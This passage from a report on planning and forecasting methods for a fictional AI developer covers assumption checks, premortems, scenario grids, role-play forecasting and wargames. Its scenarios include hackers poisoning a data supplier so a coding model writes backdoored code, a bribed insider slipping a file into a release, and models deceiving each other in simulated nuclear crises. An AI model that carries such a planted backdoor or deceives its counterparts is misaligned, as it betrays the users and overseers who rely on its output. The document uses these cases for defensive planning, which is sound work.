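RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes five steps. Planners first list an existing plan's important assumptions, meaning those that would force significant changes to the plan if they were false. They then pick out the vulnerable ones, which a plausible event could make false within the plan's time frame. For each of these they define signposts, or warning signs that the assumption is weakening. The last two steps are to choose shaping actions, which help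 the assumption hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, renames the important assumptions "load-bearing" and illustrates the method with a dinner date. Repairing an unreliable car before the date is a shaping action, and asking whether you could borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

Unstated assumptions are often the ones that matter. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind an Army concept for future warfare, 15 stated and eight unstated. In the sample they published, only the unstated ones were arguably important, such as the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective. They found unstated assumptions by asking what would have to be true for each choice in the plan to make sense. For example, Larkfield's choice to do some post-training abroad makes sense only if the host country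 lets the site keep running.

| Larkfield assumes that | What could break this within a year | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| The host country will renew the data centre's licence | A dispute between the two countries | Officials ask the operator for a list of tenants' equipment |
| The ministry will accept the ban on mass surveillance | A terrorist attack, or a new minister | Ministry lawyers propose "all lawful purposes" instead |
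| The second engineer reads each release | A rush before delivery | Most approvals take less than a minute |
| The supplier's own writers produce all its examples | Hackers get into its systems | Some examples match no writer's records |
| Managers will not skip a control to deliver on time | A penalty for late delivery | Requests for exceptions rise every month |

The assumption about managers is probably the hardest to get onto the list, because everyone can see it but nobody wants to raise it. Dewar and colleagues call such assumptions "suppressed" and suggest reviewing them occasionally, in private if necessary. It also helps to show the list to a newcomer with the note "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of". Dewar finds that this encourages people to add obvious assumptions the planners missed.

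An adversary can also fake a signpost. A host government that planned to seize the data centre might renew its licence early to keep Larkfield there. So Larkfield should also watch something the government doesn't control, such as whether other foreign tenants are quietly leaving.

The list includes dangers that Larkfield's tree leaves out, such as a new minister who wants different terms. But someone still has to judge how vulnerable each assumption is. War on the Rocks' *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* argues that generic methods such as assumption checks can't replace expertise, including deep knowledge of how another political system works. Larkfield would need someone who knows the host country well enough to tell a routine request for an equipment list from an alarming one.

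Most of the evidence that the method works comes from its developers' own cases. In late 2000 they told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue, and its head of planning was taken aback. The market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn, so it was less surprised than it might have been but not entirely prepared. Dewar admits that it is hard to measure how many surprises the method has prevented. The 1993 report proposes judging it by whether planners find it useful, but that is a weak test because people can like a method that does little for them.

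### The premortem

In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) contrasts this with the usual review, where people ask what might go wrong. *The premortem*, an online chapter, summarises Klein's procedure. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Working alone, everyone writes down reasons for the failure, including ones they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all. Afterwards the manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

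At Larkfield the leader might announce that a year has passed and the ministry has thrown out the model. Most of the dozen people in the room blame hackers or politicians. But a customer-support manager writes that Larkfield promised the ministry repairs within four hours, so at night the engineer on duty sends out repairs alone and gets the second signature in the morning. The security team had left this out of its tree and its list because it believed people followed the two-person rule. The planners can now add the night repairs to the tree. This cuts the cost of the second approval back to zero, and the release system is again the cheapest target, at $400,000. *Attack Trees* (2014), a textbook chapter that shares Schneier's title, recommends using trees in this way, to organise threats that planners found by other means.

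Klein's own cases are similar. In one, a team was building software to plan air campaigns, and a member who had been silent until then said the software would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field.

The experimental evidence for premortems is more modest than their reputation. Klein's article cites a single study, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington in 1989. According to *The premortem*, people in that study who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein described this as a 30 per cent improvement in the ability to "correctly identify" reasons, but the researchers did not assess whether the extra reasons were any good.

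In 2010, Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins compared the premortem with other ways of reviewing a plan. They gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak and divided them among five conditions. *The premortem* reports that imagining the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

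Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, got a similar result in an experiment with 53 students, which used a university's plan for making everyone change their passwords after a possible breach. The premortem reduced confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly.

Lower confidence helps if the plan is bad, but none of these results shows that the students found its real weaknesses. A 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues, described in *The premortem*, came closer. In it, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, spent 45 minutes assessing a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used the premortem and others used ordinary brainstorming. A panel that did not know which method each team had used scored the results. The premortem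 teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at finding the risks that had surprised people in the real project behind the exercise. This is the best evidence for the technique, although 101 people make only about 20 teams, and the exercise had no adversary trying to guess the plan.

Premortems can also encourage people to blame failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports this effect from three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results or set themselves goals in health or word puzzles. The premortem also lowered their confidence, but it did not change whether they took action to improve their results. At Larkfield, people might similarly blame a foreign state and overlook the unread approvals. The leader could require half of each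 person's reasons to be about something the company did, though nobody seems to have tested this remedy.

A team may not act on the faults it finds in its own plans. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed 68 people in ten teams that held premortems early in a year-long project. The teams found an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was among the main reasons, but surprisingly few teams simplified their games. Larkfield should therefore give each serious reason for failure an owner and a deadline before the meeting ends.

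### A grid of four futures

The oil company Shell helped make scenarios a standard planning tool. In the two-axis version, planners list the outside uncertainties that matter most to the plan and choose two that can vary independently. They draw these as the axes of a grid, describe the world each of the four quadrants represents, and ask how the plan would fare in it. Larkfield's planners might choose the home government's attitude and the host country's attitude.

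| | Home government accepts Larkfield's limits on use | Home government demands full control |
|---|---|---|
| Host country is friendly | The plan works as written | Larkfield can refuse and rely on its foreign customers |
| Host country is hostile | Larkfield moves its computing home with government help | Larkfield needs help from the government it is refusing |

The bottom right corner is the most useful. Larkfield has a fallback for trouble abroad and another for trouble at home, but each depends on the other side staying friendly. Someone who checked the assumptions one at a time could easily miss this.

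The same grid leads planners to leave out the insider, because an indebted engineer could take a bribe in any of the four worlds and so doesn't help distinguish between them. They can correct this by adding the engineer to all four. Where the host country is hostile, for instance, its security service may be putting pressure on staff whose families live there. Where the home government is hostile too, Larkfield can't count on that government's counter-intelligence service for help.

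Grids also tend to produce elegant scenarios that have little to do with the company's decisions. Dewar complains that organisations often commission well-researched scenarios from consultants and then struggle to relate them to their plans. He prefers to start each scenario with the failure of an assumption behind the plan, which makes the scenario relevant to it. A grid is probably most useful late in the process, for checking whether fallbacks that look sound separately would also work together.

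### How little anyone has tested

Intelligence agencies use assumption checks, scenarios and similar methods, which they call structured analytic techniques. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND review by Artner, Girven and Bruce, found that U.S. agencies had greatly increased their use of these techniques but made little effort to find out whether they improved analysis. The few relevant studies were old and gave mixed results.

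The review included a pilot study of intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014. Six of 29 CIA assessments showed use of a structured technique, as did four of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council and eight of 20 in a mixed sample. The papers that used one generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the others, which tended to assume that current trends would continue. But the reviewers judged quality themselves and did not check which papers turned out to be right. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for subjects that already called for several outcomes. Most of the scenario papers in the mixed sample did not explain how the scenarios were developed or what signs would show which one was coming true.

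Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Defenders of the technique reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which will happen. The reply is fair as long as nobody later treats the scenarios as forecasts.

*Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a doctoral dissertation, examined 12 core techniques and found moderate to strong evidence for only three: brainstorming, devil's advocacy (assigning someone to argue against the group) and the analysis of competing hypotheses (a way of comparing explanations). But Artner and colleagues cite studies in which devil's advocacy made people more confident in what they already believed. The dissertation also found that working face to face reduces creativity, which is a reason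 to keep the step in a premortem where people write alone.

For a developer, the evidence supports premortems more than attack trees, assumption lists or grids. Premortems also take little time, about an hour for a dozen people. The case for the other three methods is mostly that they make people write down their reasoning where others can criticise it.

### Common faults

Planners often base their scenarios on the last incident. After the recorder was found at OpenAI, for example, a company might sweep every meeting room and do nothing about its release system. An attack tree helps because it includes attacks that nobody has tried yet.

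Departments also tend to write scenarios about their own work. The security team imagines hackers, the lawyers imagine a letter from a minister, and the personnel office imagines a spy. An adversary may combine all three, so the writer of each scenario should ask what other departments would see at the same time.

Another common fault is giving the adversary no constraints. An attacker with unlimited money and patience defeats every measure, so the scenario can't help anyone choose between measures. Each adversary needs a budget, which writers can take from RAND's scale of operational capacity, and usually a deadline and something it is afraid to lose. Writers can then use role-play to explore how it would behave within those limits.

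Scenario writers usually report to management, so the scenario they are most likely to leave out is one that would embarrass management. A board member could ask for at least one scenario in which an executive's decision let the attacker in, and that scenario should not carry the writers' names.

### Three scenarios for later use

Each of Larkfield's scenarios is listed under its main channel, but the company could also rehearse them together, with the licence threat arriving while engineers are still looking for the fault in the code. The details are meant to give people something to decide about, but they also make the scenarios seem more likely than they are.

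*The licence (coercion).* Six weeks before delivery, the host country's communications minister privately tells Larkfield's local manager that the data centre's licence will lapse in 21 days. He offers to renew it if Larkfield lets the country's police use the model without the ban on mass surveillance. He wants to attract more foreign data centres, so he needs to avoid a public row. Losing the site would remove a third of Larkfield's computing and delay the delivery at home. The manager, whose family lives in the country, asks whether she may offer a small trial.

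*The supplier (covert interference).* Hackers working for a foreign intelligence service break into Larkfield's data supplier and add 400 doctored coding examples to one batch. They recruit nobody, because a recruit could talk, and they expect only one chance. The finished model passes its tests. Three weeks after delivery, a ministry programmer finds that code the model wrote for the passport system lets outsiders in. That week's update also contained an honest mistake, which Larkfield's engineers blame for the problem. The ministry wants an explanation by Friday.

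*The night repair (insider).* A release engineer has lost his savings. A man he met at the gym lends him $60,000 and a month later asks him to add one file to a night repair. The lender works for a gang that wants to sell passport records and has no other way to get them. Because Larkfield promised the ministry repairs within four hours, the engineer can release the file by himself and get the second signature in the morning. The vice-president who made that promise has twice refused to discuss it.

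## Forecasting what an adversary will decide: role-play, analogies and wargames

Larkfield's scenarios give each adversary a budget, a deadline and something to lose, but the writers guessed what the adversary would do next. The minister who threatens to let the data centre's licence lapse might be bluffing. Researchers have used real disputes to test several ways of predicting such decisions. One method did much better than the others, though the tests are few and suit open demands better than secret operations.

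### Experts, game theorists and other people's shoes

Most organisations ask an expert what the other side will do. Researchers call this unaided judgement, because the expert follows no set procedure. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) cites a survey of 59 professional forecasters on how their organisations predicted competitors' actions. Eighty-five per cent of the organisations used expert opinion, 8 per cent used formal game theory and 7 per cent used role-playing.

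Game theorists treat a dispute as a set of choices with values attached. They look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices from which neither side would gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose the interior ministry threatens to cancel Larkfield's contract unless the company drops its ban on mass surveillance. If Larkfield refuses, the minister can cancel and lose 3 points because the passport project stalls, or back down and lose 1 point from embarrassment. He would back down, and Larkfield's managers can work this out, so they refuse. But if he would lose 4 points from embarrassment, he cancels. The forecast depends on how bad the embarrassment would be for the minister, which outsiders don't know and he may not know either.

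Advisers often tell negotiators to put themselves in the other side's shoes. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School call this role thinking. One person reads about all the parties, imagines how each sees the situation and predicts what they will decide.

In role-play forecasting, which Green also calls simulated interaction, several people each take one role and bargain until they reach a decision. The organiser repeats this with new players and uses their decisions as forecasts. The method takes more people and time than role thinking, and students playing ministers may seem unlikely to predict what a real minister will do.

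### What happened in eight conflicts

Green's 2002 experiment used six real conflicts. He e-mailed 558 people, mostly members of the Game Theory Society, and 21 of them sent usable predictions. Other participants, mostly students, read the same descriptions of the conflicts and chose the most likely decision from a list. In the role-plays, each student read a single role and was told to stay in it, then read the description of the conflict. The groups then met, with up to about an hour in most sessions, and afterwards the players picked the option that matched their group's decision.

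The role-plays gave the right answer 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and students using unaided judgement 28 per cent. Picking options at random would have been right 27 per cent of the time. Most of the game theorists' lead over the students came from one case, which they got right 84 per cent of the time. In that case, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a harmful product, and the patients took no part in the talks. On the five conflicts where the parties dealt with each other, the game theorists did about as well as the students.

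Other researchers suggested that game theory might work better on other kinds of conflict, so Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three disputes of types that game theorists had written about and left out the drug company case. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
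|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand money from their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners dispute pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| A steelmaker's managers argue over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
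| Iraq and Syria near war over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play forecast decisions more accurately than game theorists did in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. Game theorists who had more experience or spent longer on the task did no better than the others. Before hearing any results, 77 academics, students, managers and others guessed how accurate each method would be. Their median guesses were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-play.

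Pooling the role-plays improved accuracy further. Their most common decision was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. The exception was the artists' dispute, where only 29 per cent of the 14 role-plays ended as the real dispute did. Running more role-plays reduces the effect of one odd group, but it doesn't help if most groups make the same mistake.

Role thinking, which means considering each party's role without acting it out, predicted decisions little better than chance. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year undergraduates to predict decisions in nine conflicts. The naval students were right 31 per cent of the time and the undergraduates 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for chance. Groups who acted out the roles were right 60 per cent of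 the time. This is probably because someone imagining a negotiation alone has to invent every reply, while a role-player has to respond to people who want something else. Larkfield's planners, for example, could easily imagine a calm minister who listens to their arguments.

### How far to trust these results

Green acknowledges that eight conflicts is a small sample, and the 105 role-plays were repeated attempts at the same eight. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, had already reported that role-players made 56 per cent of 143 predictions correctly, compared with 16 per cent of 172 for expert opinion. This adds little independent support, because Green reused several of those conflicts and their results. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, argued that the design of Green's first study, if anything, favoured the game theorists, but that study was built partly on Armstrong's own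 cases. In 2005 Green could find no comparison of these methods by anyone except himself and Armstrong.

Knowing the outcome may also have influenced the materials. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the list of possible decisions after the dispute had ended, and someone who knows the outcome may stress the facts that turned out to matter. On the other two, the football and nursing disputes, role-play scored 60 and 82 per cent, against 29 and 50 for the game theorists, so hindsight can't explain the whole difference.

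Deciding which answers counted as correct took some judgement too. Green asked five outside raters to score each option from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast. In three conflicts, most raters thought no option fully matched what had happened. The role-plays still averaged 6.6 on usefulness, compared with 4.3 for the game theorists and 4.1 for random choices.

The comparison put game theory at the greatest disadvantage. In the first study, the game theorists worked unpaid, spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and apparently built no formal models. Green therefore tested how game theorists respond to a problem sent by a stranger. A well-funded team that built a proper model might do better, though it would still have to estimate how embarrassed the minister would be.

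For a developer, the more serious gap is that the parties in all eight disputes knew who their opponents were and what those opponents wanted. A recruiter looking for an indebted engineer hides both, and he can choose a move that isn't on the list. Larkfield could ask three people to play the gang in its night-repair scenario and choose which employee to approach. It would probably get useful ideas for its attack tree, but it would have no evidence about how often such players make the same choices as real criminals.

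### Learning from similar cases

Structured analogies is a cheaper method that needs only a few experts and someone to manage them. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked experts to list as many similar past cases as they could, rate how similar each was to the new one, and match each case's outcome to one of the possible decisions. The manager, rather than the experts, then works out the forecast, for instance by taking the outcome of the most similar case. This keeps experts from building the whole forecast around one vivid case.

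Experts who used structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time across eight conflicts, compared with 32 per cent for experts who used no procedure. Among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, 60 per cent of forecasts were right, which is nearly as accurate as role-play. But the researchers may have picked out this subgroup after seeing the results, and few companies employ somebody who has lived through two similar disputes. Letting the experts work together did not help.

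An expert working for Larkfield might list Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which ended in cancelled contracts and a ban. She might add Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, after which the FBI found another way in and dropped its court case. She could also include the United Arab Emirates' threat in 2010 to suspend BlackBerry's services over access to messages, which the government withdrew days before the deadline, saying the company now complied with its rules. If she rates their similarity to Larkfield's situation at 8, 4 and 6 out of 10, the Anthropic dispute is the closest match, so the forecast is cancellation and punishment. If she thinks Larkfield's government behaves more like the Emirates', the forecast is a compromise.

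The choice of cases can decide the answer before anyone rates them. Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to what they called the "global warming alarm movement", a name that already suggested a false alarm. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) found their general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". Larkfield has a similar problem, even if it hasn't prejudged the answer, because disputes become famous when a company refuses and a government retaliates, while companies that quietly give in seldom make the news. Former officials and lawyers who handled such cases may remember some of the quiet ones, so Larkfield should ask them for analogies too.

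### A demand with a week to answer

A role-play for Larkfield could begin with a bombing in the capital, three months before the model is due. On Monday the interior ministry sends a letter asking Larkfield to replace its ban on mass surveillance with permission for "all lawful purposes" by the following Monday. The board has already decided to refuse and wants to know how the ministry will respond.

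Six people play each round. Each first reads a half-page role that includes something the others don't know, then a two-page description of the dispute that is the same for everybody.

| Role | What only this player knows |
|---|---|
| Interior minister | He has privately promised the prime minister a success within a month |
| Ministry's head of purchasing | How soon a rival developer could replace Larkfield |
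| Police technology chief | She asked to search everybody's messages, but could manage with named suspects |
| Larkfield's chief executive | The board will not drop the ban, but he may change anything else |
| Larkfield's head of government sales | The contract is worth 15 per cent of next year's income |
| Larkfield's lawyer | A court would need at least three months to rule on any penalty |

Larkfield doesn't know how soon the rival could deliver, so it prepares two versions of the purchasing role, one in which the rival needs nine months and one in which it needs six weeks. Ten groups play each version, which takes 120 people if nobody plays twice. Using repeat players would cost less, but they would already know how their last game ended. An hour of play represents the week, and the organiser announces a new day about every eight minutes. Players may hold private meetings, threaten each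 other and improvise, as long as they stay in character.

Before the first round, Larkfield lists the possible decisions: the ministry accepts the ban, agrees to narrower wording such as searches of named suspects under a court order, extends the deadline, cancels the contract, or cancels it and adds a penalty. A sixth option is "something else", with space to describe it. When the hour is up, each player writes down the decision and its terms before talking to anyone. If a group hasn't finished, its players write what they think would have happened, and the organiser keeps those answers separate. Two people who don't know which version a group played then classify the "something else" answers. The organiser also notes any move that Larkfield's planners had not considered, such as the police chief going to the newspapers.

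Suppose the results look like this:

| Ministry's decision | Rival needs nine months | Rival needs six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the ban | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees to narrower wording | 6 | 3 |
| Extends the deadline | 2 | 0 |
| Cancels | 1 | 5 |
| Cancels and adds a penalty | 1 | 2 |

The forecast is a compromise if the rival is slow and cancellation if it is quick. Larkfield now needs to find out which is true, and has good reason to draft the narrower wording before anybody asks for it. Six out of ten doesn't mean a 60 per cent probability, because even if the ten groups were a fair sample, the share in a very long series of such role-plays could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. All 20 groups also worked from the same description, so they could all be wrong in the same way if, for example, the real minister wants a public fight with a technology company and the description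 doesn't mention it.

Armstrong recommends players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent. Larkfield might hire former civil servants for the ministry's roles, but it probably doesn't need an exact match. In the steel dispute, Green gave the leading roles in some groups to students who called themselves natural leaders or quantitative experts. Five of those eight groups predicted the decision, as did five of the nine whose roles he assigned at random. Larkfield's own managers are a poor choice to play the minister because they may portray him as they hope he will behave.

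Green estimates that a good description takes about 40 hours of expert time to write, and that a student's hour costs at most a sixth of an expert's. The whole exercise would then cost about as much as 60 expert hours, not counting rooms and recruiting. Larkfield can't comfortably do this in the week after a letter arrives, so it should run the exercise months ahead and repeat a few rounds with the real facts if a demand comes. It also has to disguise the company and the country so that 120 strangers don't learn that its board won't move and how long a court would take.

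The company then has to be willing to believe an unwelcome result. When New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, executives at Contact Energy, a private competitor, role-played the new companies. The executives ignored the exercise because the players' behaviour conflicted so strongly with their own beliefs about the market. One manager told Green that it had foretold the future, "as we were to find out to our cost". Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* describes a Vietnam War role-play by senior American officers in which not bombing North Vietnam worked better than limited or full-scale bombing. The US government went ahead with bombing. Both stories come from supporters of the method, and people rarely tell stories about role-plays that managers were right to ignore.

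### What a wargame adds

Role-play forecasting simulates one decision many times. A wargame usually plays out a longer chain of decisions once or a few times, with an umpire who decides what each move leads to. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three sizes of game. In a decision game, players spend an hour or two answering questions about a situation. A tabletop exercise takes longer, and the players' moves change the story. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and takes months of preparation and a separate team of umpires.

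Wargame designers Peter Perla and ED McGrady argued in *Why Wargaming Works* (2011) that games affect people through the story that players help to create and experience. A manager who has lost a data centre in a game will probably take the licence clause more seriously than one who has read a memo about it. But a game with a silly premise can be just as memorable, so players' enthusiasm isn't evidence that the game was realistic.

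In *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider argue for games as a research method. Games can provide evidence about decisions that are too rare or too secret to leave much historical record, such as how leaders react to an attack on their nuclear command systems. Researchers can also run the same game many times while changing one condition, as Larkfield does with its rival supplier. How far the findings apply elsewhere depends on who plays, how realistic the setting is and what the rules allow.

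A wargame can show that a sequence of moves is possible, that two departments understand a rule differently, or that players keep reaching for an option the plan doesn't cover. It can't show how likely a sequence is, because the umpire decides many of the steps. If the umpire rules that the foreign hackers get into Larkfield's supplier, the players learn something about their own response but nothing about the hackers' chances of getting in. Companies also use exercises to rehearse their staff. These need a different design, because the organiser wants people to practise the plan rather than do things its authors didn't expect.

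### Forty-three races to advanced AI

The largest published set of games about AI developers comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise created by researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Most games had eight to 12 players. Players included staff of AI companies and insurers, students, think-tank researchers and attendees of effective altruism conferences, many of whom worry about AI risk. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

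Four teams play, two as governments and two as technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to spend its research effort. It may keep either secret. Each team commits to its moves without seeing the others', and the facilitator then announces what happened. Research moves the teams up a ladder of AI capabilities, and the facilitator tracks their budgets and their military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

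Players stole model weights or research secrets in nearly every game. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. American companies usually sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Governments mostly reacted late. Players usually cooperated only when a government made them, through nationalisation or a public-private partnership, and even then they often deceived each other.

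Theft of weights is common in these games partly because the rules give every team cyber strength and permission to act in secret, and players face no real-life consequences for using them. Its frequency in the games therefore doesn't show that real theft is nearly certain. The same three people helped design the game, facilitated the sessions, ruled on the moves and wrote the paper. They exchanged lessons between games, and written records existed for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge these limits. Because the games shared rules and facilitators, their results may agree because of shared assumptions, as repeated runs of one computer model can.

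In the games, American companies and leaders often clashed over AI in autonomous weapons, then made a deal over policy or resources. When Anthropic and the Pentagon later clashed over the same subject, in 2026, they made no deal. One case can't refute the pattern, but a developer that had treated the games as a forecast would have expected a compromise and might not have prepared for a ban.

Games can also influence later games. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for *AI 2027* (2025), a widely read scenario in which American and Chinese developers race towards superintelligence and China steals an American model's weights. Players who have read it may follow its plot in later exercises, and an organiser could easily mistake their moves for independent evidence.

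Larkfield can still use the recurring moves as a checklist. If players keep stealing weights, playing down safety or deceiving their partners, its planners should check whether their scenarios include those moves. They need other evidence to estimate how likely each move is.

### Language models as players

A company that can't recruit 120 people might let language models play the roles. A thousand rounds would cost little, nobody outside the company would learn about the dispute, and the organiser could change one fact at a time. But models may not decide as people would.

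Max Lamparth and colleagues tested this in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), using an invented crisis between the United States and China. They compared teams drawn from 214 national-security experts with language models simulating such teams. The overall approaches of humans and models were broadly similar, but their specific actions differed significantly. The simulated teams' choices depended on which model was used and whether it simulated a discussion before deciding. These discussions were shallow and unnaturally harmonious. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a serious problem for using them to predict how a particular minister will react.

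Those models are now old. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models reasoned about each other's intentions and tried to deceive one another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever chose to give in fully. Humans did not play the same games, so the experiment doesn't measure how the models differ from people. Still, real leaders have been through several nuclear crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, and a planner who relied on these models might greatly overestimate how readily the interior minister would escalate.

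A thousand rounds with one model are also much less informative than they appear. They show quite precisely how that model responds to that description, but the same tendencies affect every round. Testing the models on Green's eight conflicts wouldn't show whether they forecast well either, because he published the descriptions and outcomes, and a model may have learned both in training. A fair test needs disputes that ended after the model's training data did, with forecasts recorded before the outcomes were known.

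Until somebody runs that test, Larkfield could use models to prepare the human role-play. A model can check the two-page description for gaps, or play the ministry 50 times while staff collect moves that aren't on the list of options. In one round, the ministry might accept the ban and then ask Larkfield's data supplier for the engineers who could build the search tool. The supplier's contract should cover that move, even if nobody knows how often a real minister would make it.

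## Putting probabilities on the scenarios

Larkfield can't prepare equally for the licence threat, the hacked supplier and the night repair, so somebody has to judge how likely each one is. The written scenarios are a poor guide because their details make them seem more likely than they are.

### Why a good story seems likely

The supplier scenario needs at least five things to happen: hackers get into the supplier, their examples pass Larkfield's filters, the model learns the flaw, the flaw survives testing, and the ministry uses the faulty code before anyone notices. Suppose each step has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. Each step is then likely, but the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The scenario also includes an honest mistake in the same week's update. If that has a 10 per cent chance, the probability of the whole scenario falls below 2 per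 cent, even though the added detail makes it a better story.

Professional forecasters also make this mistake, which psychologists call a conjunction error. In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, averaging 0.14 per cent. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations, averaging 0.47 per cent. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it requires the same suspension and an invasion as well.

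The change in wording more than tripled the estimate, but no forecaster saw both questions, so none contradicted himself. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a route to a breakdown that the first group had overlooked, in which case 0.14 was too low rather than 0.47 too high. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely a suspension would be after an invasion, and this higher figure raises their answer.

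Adding a motive can have a similar effect. One group of students estimated how likely it was that a convicted smuggler had killed an employee, and another estimated how likely it was that he had done so "to prevent him from talking to the police." The second group gave higher estimates. The lost savings of Larkfield's engineer make the night repair story more convincing in the same way. The planners can partly protect themselves by estimating the probability of any unapproved change to a release before anyone reads the story. Asking for counts also helps, such as how many of 100 similar companies would have an unapproved change in a year.

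*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers a more general explanation. People judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and "unpacking" a description, or listing the specific possibilities it covers, usually makes the event seem more likely.

*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested this on doctors. It described a heart-attack patient to 52 physicians and asked each about one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year, living one to ten years, or living longer. Only one of these could happen, but the average estimates added up to 164 per cent. In another test, 59 hospital doctors considered a woman with abdominal pain. Those who saw two named diagnoses put 50 per cent on "none of the above". Those whose list named three more diagnoses put a total of 69 per cent on those three and "none of the above".

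Larkfield's planners would probably make the same mistake if they listed their three scenarios and "anything else". They should split "anything else" into possibilities as specific as the rest, such as a stolen laptop or a supplier's bankruptcy. A total of 100 per cent still wouldn't prove the estimates right. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100 per cent for judgements of two opposite outcomes, although support theory predicts that they will add up to exactly 100.

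### Tetlock's scenario exercise

Developing scenarios can make forecasts less accurate, according to evidence in Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which the economist Bryan Caplan summarises in *Mind Wide Open* on Bet On It. Tetlock had political experts think through different ways Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards, every outcome seemed more likely to them, and the average expert's total for Canada was 158 per cent. They also raised their probabilities for things that did not happen.

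Open-minded experts, whom Tetlock calls "foxes", usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain everything by one theory. In this exercise, though, foxes who specialised in the topic did worst, perhaps because they could imagine more ways for each outcome to happen. Larkfield's expert on the host country might have the same problem. Dividing all her figures by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100, but her figures for the outcomes with the best stories would probably still be too high.

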